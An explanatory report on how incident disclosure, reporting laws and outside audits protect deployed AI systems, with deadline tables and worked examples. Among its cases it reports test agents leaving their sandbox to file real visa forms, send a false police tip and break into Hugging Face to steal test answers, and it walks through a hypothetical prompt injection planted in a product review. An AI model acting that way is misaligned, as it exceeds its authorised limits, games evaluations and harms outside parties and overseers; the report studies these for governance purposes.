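# Incident disclosure and model auditability as defences for deployed AI systems

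## How disclosure and outside audits protect deployed AI systems

An organisation can protect an AI system directly by filtering the text that goes in and comes out, restricting who may log in, or limiting the files and programs the system can reach. Incident disclosure and outside audits protect it indirectly. Disclosure means telling other people that something has gone wrong. In an audit, an outside party checks the system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated question or standard. Both change what people know and what they must answer for, but the system becomes safer only if those people then act.

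Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that an algorithm cannot be held accountable, because it is not a moral or legal agent. The organisation that designs or deploys it can be, which they take to mean answerable for the system, its behaviour and its possible effects. Disclosure and outside audits will not stop an attack in progress, so an organisation needs them alongside its filters and access controls.

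### The parties and the terms

The *developer* trains an AI model, and the *deployer* uses it in a product or in its own work. One company is often both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. *Users* work with the product directly, but a system can also harm people who have never used it. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a woman in China who was publicly shamed for jaywalking because an image-recognition system detected her picture on the side of a bus. *Regulators* are public authorities that can demand information and impose penalties. *Auditors* are outside examiners.

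The signs of an incident may be scattered among a cloud provider, a developer and the companies that build on its model, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users also still need clarifying, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from NIST, the US standards institute, about a meeting of more than 400 participants.

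A *flaw* is a weakness in an AI system that could cause an incident, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An *AI security incident* is an event that compromises an AI system, its data or its surrounding software, or in which the system itself crosses a security boundary. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) makes a related distinction between AI as the object of an attack, such as model theft, and AI as the subject, where its use or malfunction causes the harm.

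A *control incident* is narrower. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, covers AI agents, which carry out actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. The guidance calls them "super intelligence" agents. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so breaches its operator's limits or safeguards. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may qualify even though nobody has broken into a computer. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page does not qualify, because an adversary directed it, although the event may well be a security incident.

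A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. There is disagreement about whether to count near misses as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires that harm occurred. Two catalogues covering the same events can therefore have different totals. Laws have their own definitions, mostly tied to particular kinds of serious harm.

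*Private disclosure* goes to a limited audience, such as a regulator, an affected customer or another developer. *Public disclosure* is available to anyone. *Auditability* is how well an outside party can check claims about a model with the access, records and resources available. A company that welcomes auditors can still have low auditability if it kept no logs, because the auditors would have little to check.

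### Who needed to know about the ChatGPT data exposure

In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users other people's information. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the bug to redis-py, an open-source library that the company used to fetch user data from a cache, a store of recently used information. The library shared a pool of connections among many requests. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and produced an error, but sometimes the type matched and one user got another user's data.

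At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a surge of cancelled requests, triggering a bug that showed some users the titles of strangers' chats. During a nine-hour window, the bug may also have exposed the names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active at the time. It did not expose full card numbers.

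Different groups needed different information about the incident. OpenAI notified affected subscribers, who needed to know which details had leaked. It sent a patch to the library's maintainers, who needed to know the technical cause. The public account let other companies running the same library learn that they should update it.

Data protection regulators in South Korea and Italy faulted OpenAI for not reporting the breach to them. South Korea's regulator counted 687 affected users in the country. It found insufficient grounds to conclude that OpenAI had neglected its security duties, but fined it 3.6 million won (less than 3,000 US dollars) for failing to report the breach, according to Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI*. Italy's regulator counted 440 affected Italians and held that OpenAI should have notified it directly, according to Lewis Silkin's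 *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). That complaint was one part of a much wider order with a €15 million fine. The Court of Rome annulled the whole order in March 2026, ruling that the Irish regulator had jurisdiction, and left open whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

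The Korean decision shows that a company can have adequate safeguards, suffer a breach anyway, publish a detailed account of it, and still fail in its duty to notify the responsible authority.

### What disclosure sets in motion

Disclosure most directly benefits the victims. Someone who learns that a stranger may have seen their email address and the last four digits of their card can be suspicious of a message that quotes those digits to seem genuine. A notice helps only if it arrives before the fraud and is specific enough to act on. OpenAI could write to the right people only because it had records from several data sources, which it combined to work out whom the bug had affected.

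Disclosure also lets others repair the same weakness. When the organisation finds the cause, it tells the maintainer of the faulty component, who issues a fix that every other user can install. But publishing a flaw also informs attackers, who may exploit it before users install the fix.

Software security settled on a compromise over disclosure long before the current AI industry existed. In October 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for software flaws, announced that it would publish every flaw reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. CERT/CC (2000) allowed exceptions, for instance when attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The center explained in its policy that researchers often published before vendors had a fair chance to respond, but that many did so because they saw no other way to make a vendor act. The deadline gave vendors time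 to respond while putting pressure on them to do so. The practice became known as "responsible disclosure". The center prefers *coordinated disclosure*, arguing in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that the word "responsible" shifts attention from solving the problem to judging who is good or bad.

The slowest benefit of disclosure comes from collecting reports, because a single incident may be a fluke but a few hundred can show which failures recur. McGregor set up the AI Incident Database for this purpose under the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and non-profit groups. McGregor based it partly on aviation, where investigators file accidents and lesser incidents in a shared database, and credits this practice with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, though safety equipment and training improved over the same decades. McGregor also drew on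 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly known software flaw an identifying number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

The AI Incident Database held a little over 1,000 reports in 2020. By September 2024 it had collected more than 3,300, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). One incident can have many reports, and the entry on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes began with 18. The database contained 874 incidents in January 2025, when researchers downloaded the full set for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025).

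*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents an analysis of 169 incidents between 1988 and 2021, in which 95% involved no attacker. On that evidence, an organisation that prepares only for hostile outsiders would overlook most of what goes wrong. But the sample came from public media, and a chatbot that insults customers is more likely to make the news than a quiet theft of training data. The same bias affects the main databases, which draw primarily on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes. Because these databases count failures that became public, a rising total may mean that systems are failing more often, or only that journalists are paying more attention.

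How incidents are classified also affects how useful the records are. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *OpenAI Fined for ChatGPT Data Breach Exposing South Korean Users' Personal Information* (2023), lists the ChatGPT exposure as an AI incident and describes it as a malfunction in the AI system. But the fault was in ordinary caching software, not the language model. The entry is therefore relevant to someone asking whether AI products are safe to use, but not to someone studying how models misbehave.

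### What an audit adds

Financial auditors faced a difficulty similar to that of auditing AI when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer". In the 1970s, a major fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors increasingly had to examine those systems directly.

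Early auditors of algorithms also worked from the outside. Journalists and researchers sent inputs to a commercial product and studied the outputs. One such audit found that facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues noted that outsiders usually audited a product after it had already affected people, and could not see the training data or the intermediate versions of a model. They proposed an *internal* audit, in which a dedicated team of employees reviews a product before launch and produces documents that others can inspect.

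Employees can see more of an AI system than outsiders can, but their employer has an interest in what they conclude. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued for independent auditors with privileged and secure access to private information. Its larger concern was *verifiable claims*, which are statements that could turn out to be false and that evidence can make more or less likely. "We delete conversations after 30 days" is a verifiable claim if someone can inspect the storage, unlike "We take privacy seriously."

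An audit can protect a deployed system by finding a fault before an attacker does. The auditor reports the fault privately, and the developer fixes it. Outsiders help because a team that has worked on a product for months shares assumptions about how it can fail. The best evidence so far comes from testing before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in new models, which the developers addressed before launch.

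Outside audits also check a developer's security claims, mostly for the benefit of people outside the company. A hospital choosing an AI product cannot inspect the developer's security itself. It can read the developer's assurances, but the developer profits from the sale, and commercial pressure can lead its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. An independent auditor can compare those assurances with configurations, records and interviews, then publish a conclusion that gives customers better evidence than the company's word without revealing its secrets.

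The third effect is deterrence. A developer that expects outside scrutiny has a reason to fix problems early. Brundage and colleagues add in the 2026 paper that, without audits, a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one at lower cost, and buyers cannot tell the two apart. They argue that audits make the difference visible, so careful developers can win business. This is plausible, but it requires buyers who ask for audits or regulators who act on poor results. Where neither exists, a poor result does the developer little harm. If only some companies take part, the careful ones may end up paying for audits that their rivals avoid.

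### How each practice supports the other

Disclosure on its own shows readers only the incidents that the organisation chose to report. A company that publishes five accounts a year may have had five incidents or fifty. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that regular sharing can show that an organisation finds and acknowledges incidents, but that it would take another mechanism to show that the record is complete. An audit can be that mechanism. The auditor obtains the internal alerts, support tickets and incident files, takes a sample, and compares it with what the organisation told regulators, customers and the public. The auditor may also learn from staff interviews about events that were never filed, and reports as a finding any serious event missing from the disclosures.

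Few outside evaluators could do this. According to Brundage and colleagues, most had only the access of an ordinary user as of December 2025, so they could see how a model responded but not what was in the company's incident files.

Information also flows from incidents to audits. McGregor gives the example of an engineer building a self-driving car who reads about the woman on the bus and adds pictures of people on vehicles to the safety tests. Similarly, an auditor who reads the account of the ChatGPT bug can cancel large numbers of requests under heavy load and check whether any reply reaches the wrong user. OpenAI added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it, and an auditor can ask whether similar services have one. Questioning the model would not reveal this bug, which is a good argument for auditing the whole service.

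Incident records can also help test an audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues compared their proposed list of risks for auditors with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every case except those involving specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm.

Official advice has begun to address disclosure and outside audits together. In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to prepare for incidents before they happen by working with independent auditors and opening a channel for reports from affected third parties. The last three practices in the guidance cover informing affected parties, the government and the public. The guidance is non-binding and deals mainly with training and testing, although the agencies say it may also apply to deployers.

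## Deciding what to report, to whom and how fast

When an AI system leaks data or does something nobody asked it to do, its operator has to classify the event, find out which laws apply, record when each deadline started, and send the first private notices before the cause is clear. These steps overlap because a deadline can start while engineers are still working out what happened.

### Classifying the event

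In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed real government forms. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications during May and August. The department processed none of them and said the episode had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

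The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA separates cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem. Anthropic's model had instructions to work in a practice environment but left it for a live government website. Nobody broke into anything, and to Hoefer the event looks a lot like a control incident. The category applies even when an event affects nobody outside the company.

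One event can belong to both categories. If an agent breaks into another company's server without instruction, its operator has had a control incident and the other company has had a cybersecurity incident. A control incident can also happen without hacking, for instance when an agent moves physical machinery or contacts outsiders without authorisation.

The classification depends on whether an attacker directed the agent, which can be hard to find out. Investigators need the text the agent read as well as a list of its actions, and they may have to send the first notices before they have found that text.

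Deciding what counts as a near miss takes some judgement. An agent that tries one forbidden web address and gives up is not much of a warning, but one that tries forty, with a single firewall rule between it and the open internet, looks much more like a near miss. The US government's older definition of a cybersecurity incident already covers some near misses, since it includes events that put a system in imminent danger.

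The agencies advise organisations to settle their indicators, criteria and severity scores before an incident occurs. They list a severity scale as future work, so for now each organisation has to write its own. NIST has also listed an update of its general incident response guidelines as future work.

### Reporting laws for AI developers

No single US federal law is aimed at the developers of highly capable AI, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the event also involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under an industry rule. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, it put Emil Michael,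 an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process. But at the end of November, federal law still did not clearly require companies to report an agent's escape (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that fills part of this gap. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The term covers four kinds of event:

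- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

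The statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

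Even the theft of the weights of the world's most capable model would not be reportable under the first category unless somebody got hurt. The laws also apply to few companies. New York's and California's both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A bank that runs its customer service on such a model but did not train it has no duty under either law.

Reports under these laws are private. New York exempts them from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. From 2028 a state office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The public will also be able to report incidents, which could matter when someone else notices one before the developer does. If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general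 can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority.

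Under the definition both articles use, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is wider than the American definition because it includes harm caused indirectly and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. It still excludes near misses, because something harmful must have happened.

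"Without undue delay" is vague, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to send a first report within 2 days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

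The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 73 relies on those rules to define which systems are high-risk, so in practice its reporting duty will not apply until they do.

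Under Article 26, a company that deploys a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

The amending law also changes who will receive some of these reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it will receive serious incident reports about them. A developer that sells a recruitment tool based on its own model would report to the AI Office, while a firm that builds the same tool on another company's model would still report to a national authority.

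### Duties that already bind deployers

Most companies that use AI have never trained a frontier model, so their reporting duties come mainly from older laws about data, investors and cybersecurity. These laws apply whether or not an AI system was involved.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, called the controller, must notify its data protection authority of a breach of that data unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A supplier that handles the data on the controller's behalf must inform the controller of a breach without undue delay. Merken and Scarcella report that all 50 US states require companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, though the details differ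 by state.

Companies with shares on a US stock market must also consider Form 8-K, a notice to investors filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Unlike the other notices here, the filing is public, so a company that had planned to tell only its regulators may have to disclose the incident to everyone.

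NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, banking, health, cloud computing and online marketplaces. These organisations must report incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other requirements. For example, if attackers are exploiting a flaw in a coding assistant that customers install on their own computers, the maker has 24 hours to send a first warning.

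A comparable US law for critical infrastructure, CIRCIA, will require operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. Congress passed it in 2022, but the rule to put it into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
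|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New York State; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | From 1 January 2027 |
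| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | A state agency | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority, or the AI Office for systems built on the provider's own model | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
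| GDPR | 72 hours from awareness; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high | Data protection authority | Since May 2018 |
| SEC Form 8-K | Four business days from finding the incident material | Investors and the public | Since December 2023 |
| NIS2 | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National incident response team or authority | Since October 2024, through national laws |
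| Cyber Resilience Act | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | National incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Since 11 September 2026 |

### When the clock starts

The deadlines start at different moments. California's starts at discovery of the incident. New York's starts once the developer reasonably believes an incident occurred, so a company cannot wait for certainty. The SEC's four days start only when management decides the incident is material, but management may not unreasonably delay that decision.

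None of these deadlines is counted from the event, so a company with poor monitoring can meet every one and still tell its victims far too late. In July 2026, another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the department heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and a 72-hour rule would not have shortened that part.

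According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but took a month to tell the government and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

Several of the laws are designed to prevent this kind of wait. NIS2 requires only a brief warning on the first day, and the GDPR lets an organisation supply information in stages. An organisation can also prepare by keeping a list of named security contacts at its regulators, suppliers and largest customers.

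### Four events run through the definitions

The next table applies the definitions to four events. In the first, a deployed assistant reads a web page containing a hidden instruction (a prompt injection) and sends customer data to an attacker. In the second, somebody breaks into a vendor's systems and takes the names and email addresses of an AI company's account holders. The third is Anthropic's visa-form episode. In the fourth, an agent tries to upload an internal file to an outside website without being instructed to, and a network rule blocks the upload.

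| Event | US federal guidance | State laws on frontier AI | EU AI Act | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant leaks customer data after a prompt injection | Cybersecurity incident, because an attacker directed the assistant | No, unless it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm | Arguable for the model's developer, if the leak breaches data protection law | GDPR and US state breach laws; perhaps NIS2 and Form 8-K |
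| Vendor breach exposes account details | Cybersecurity incident | No | Unlikely, because no AI system malfunctioned | GDPR: the vendor tells the AI company, which assesses the risk and notifies the authority |
| Model files real forms instead of practice ones | Probably a control incident | Unlikely: no injury, and no clear deception or catastrophic risk | Unlikely: none of the listed harms | None obvious; the guidance calls for coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government |
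| Agent's upload blocked internally | Control near miss | No, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows catastrophic risk | No, because no harm followed | None, if no personal data left the company |

The firmest reporting duties apply to ordinary events. A company may have 72 hours to notify a regulator if someone steals a list of email addresses, though the theft has little to do with AI. It may have no binding duty to report that a model got out of its test environment and filed visa applications with the US government. This is largely because data protection law is older and covers the exposure of personal data in itself, whereas most AI laws require a report only after physical injury or large losses.

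The first row also shows why the cause matters less for legal duties than for repairs. Customers whose data has leaked need to be notified whether an attacker or the assistant was responsible. Engineers need to know which it was, because a filter against hidden instructions will not help if hidden instructions did not cause the leak.

### One leak, hour by hour

A made-up version of the first event shows how the notices fit together. A US-listed online marketplace, with its main European office in Brussels, runs a support assistant on another company's model. The assistant can read product reviews and look up sellers' records. An attacker plants an instruction in a review, and the assistant sends out the names and driving-licence numbers of 4,000 sellers, some in Belgium and some in California. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer confirms from the logs that the data leaked. The example assumes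 that the incident is serious enough for NIS2.

| Time | Step or notice | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. (hour 0) | Internal | Staff write down the time, cut the assistant's access to sellers' records and save the logs. The GDPR and NIS2 clocks start. |
| Monday, noon (hour 3) | Notice to the model's developer | The planted text and how the assistant responded, without any sellers' data |
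| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (hour 24) | Early warning to Belgium's cybersecurity centre | Whether the company suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries may be affected |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. (hour 48) | Notice to the 4,000 sellers | What leaked, what the company has done, and how to watch for identity fraud |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. (hour 72) | Notice to the data protection authority | The kind of breach, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences, the measures taken and a contact |
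| Thursday, 9 a.m. (hour 72) | Fuller notification to the cybersecurity centre | A first assessment of severity and impact |
| The following Tuesday | Form 8-K, if management decided on Wednesday that the incident was material | The nature, scope and timing of the incident, and its likely effect on the business |
| One month after Thursday's notification | Final report to the cybersecurity centre | The probable cause and the repairs |

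The company chose two of these times itself. No law in the table sets a deadline for telling the model's developer, but an early warning is useful because the same trick may work on the developer's other customers. The company must notify the sellers without undue delay because a stolen licence number puts them at high risk, and the notice is most useful before somebody opens an account in their name. California separately gives companies 30 days to notify its residents, so Wednesday's notice would meet that deadline early if it follows the state's required format.

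The GDPR's 72-hour deadline includes nights and weekends. If the engineer had confirmed the leak on a Friday evening, the notice would have been due on Monday evening, after one working day.

The company does not need a complete explanation to meet any of the first deadlines. On Tuesday it may say only that it suspects an attack, and by Thursday it can give a range for the number of sellers affected and promise to correct it later. But it needs one person to track what it has told each recipient. Otherwise it may tell the sellers that 4,000 people are affected and the regulator that 6,000 are.

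### Voluntary channels

A regulator may hold a useful warning for months and may have no legal way to pass it on, so organisations also share information with each other.

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, opened an AI incident sharing service in October 2024. An organisation submits an account of an attack or failure, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing it to a group of trusted members. The service suits an event such as the poisoned review, where others can learn from the technique without knowing who the victim was. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, which gives participants a common vocabulary.

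The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. For example, a developer can warn its rivals that a particular trick defeats safety training, without publishing the trick. The information reaches the companies best placed to act on it, but a hospital or bank that uses their models is not a party to the agreement.

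Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) serve particular industries, such as finance, health and information technology. Their members exchange traces of an attack, such as malicious web addresses and the fingerprints of harmful files, and advice on blocking it. They commonly label each message under the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely it may be shared. A red label limits it to the individual recipients, amber to their organisations and those organisations' clients who need to know, and green to the wider community. The federal guidance on control incidents is labelled "clear", so anyone may share it.

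Government agencies also accept voluntary reports. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for sharing information with NIST, the NSA and CISA about control incidents and near misses. CISA also has a general form for cyber incidents, which it expanded in November 2026 to collect more detail about attackers' techniques.

None of these channels replaces a legal notice. If the marketplace reported the poisoned review to MITRE on Monday afternoon but did not give the notice required by the GDPR, it could still be in breach by Thursday.

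### Whether anyone had to report the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, to get the test's answers. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and the EU's AI Office. It is unclear whether any law required either disclosure.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the breach arguably fell outside the definition in the state laws. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the category about deception could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour probably does not apply, because OpenAI was measuring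 hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.

The last condition, that the incident show a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider one break-in with modest losses far from mass death or a billion dollars of damage. Someone could argue that the incident qualifies, because the definition of catastrophic risk expressly mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and this was one. Arnold and Llerena accept that such abilities raise the stakes, but answer that most improvements in AI do the same. Four months later, Fischer and Presta wrote that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met the standard.

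Arnold and Llerena also object that the test is circular, because the law makes reporting depend on answers that the report is supposed to help produce. A developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a larger danger, until it has investigated. Even when an incident is reportable, the report might reveal little, since the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Officials would still not know how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, what instructions the agents had, or how long the company took to notice.

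In Europe, the AI Office judged OpenAI's notice insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the breach caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious harm to rights or property. The Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but its guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

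The Code of Practice complicates the question by giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI has signed it, which is a good reason to expect a report from OpenAI. The Code is weaker evidence that the Act requires every developer to report such a breach, because a voluntary code cannot add a fifth kind of harm to a statutory definition. A developer that never signed could rely on the text of the Act, and the Commission would then have to show that a break-in fits one of the four harms already listed.

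### How wide the duty should be

Narrow reporting thresholds have practical advantages. The people who can explain an incident are usually the same people who are trying to stop it, and each extra form takes them away from that work. A single cyber incident at a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. An office that receives a thousand reports of blocked web requests may also take longer to notice the one about stolen model weights.

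Europe's experience with the GDPR lends this some support. Its reporting threshold is low, since organisations must report a breach unless it is unlikely to pose any risk. In November 2025, after seven years of overseeing this duty, the European Commission proposed limiting it to breaches that are likely to pose a high risk and giving organisations 96 hours to report instead of 72.

The argument for wide thresholds is that they let governments learn about failures that have not yet hurt anyone. If a law covers only deaths and enormous losses, officials will mostly receive reports of events they have already seen on the news. Hoefer notes that researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, have recommended adding near misses to reporting rules. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose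 a security failure. They would include model theft and loss of control even where no harm results.

They would also keep the burden down by asking for less in each report. A wide class of events would need only a short notice, and today's narrow thresholds would apply to more demanding disclosures. If writing a full report would hinder containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice and add the details afterwards. Less urgent events could go into a periodic report, possibly in anonymised and aggregated form. They also warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer assessments or to do them badly.

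This seems better than a single threshold, whether high or low. Anthropic would have had to send the government only a paragraph about the visa forms, which is not much to ask, and officials could have requested more. But the scheme eases the burden on companies more than the burden on officials, who would still have to read the short notices and pick out the few that matter. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that governments would need more staff and expertise, and probably help from outside auditors.

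Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Even when a report reaches an authority, the law may limit who else can see it. Arnold and Llerena write that some US state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about a developer's internal use of its models, although the federal government is usually better placed to act on a threat to national security. The EU's AI Act, however, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries if they first sign an agreement to protect it.

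## Publishing an account of an incident

Regulators keep many incident reports confidential, so other companies and the public often hear of an incident only if the organisation involved publishes an account of it. Few laws require this, apart from the rules for publicly listed companies, so the organisation usually decides whether to publish, when, and how much to reveal.

### When to go public

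Some incidents do not need a public account because people who were not affected could do little with the information. For example, if a shop's AI assistant shows one customer another's delivery address because an employee linked the wrong accounts, the shop can write to both customers and correct the link.

Publishing is more useful when outsiders can act on the account. Other companies may run the same software or give an agent the same kind of task, and the organisation may be unable to identify some victims. Publishing also makes sense when the news will come out anyway. The online marketplace in the earlier example has to write to 4,000 sellers about their driving-licence numbers. One of them will probably forward the letter to a journalist, so the company should have its own account ready the day the letters go out.

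A regular schedule can reduce some of the disagreement over these decisions. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long description of a model's behaviour and risks, with each new model, and a risk report every three to six months. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it is now trying to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often. A schedule suits minor cases that are most informative when reported together, but a serious incident should be disclosed without waiting for the next scheduled report.

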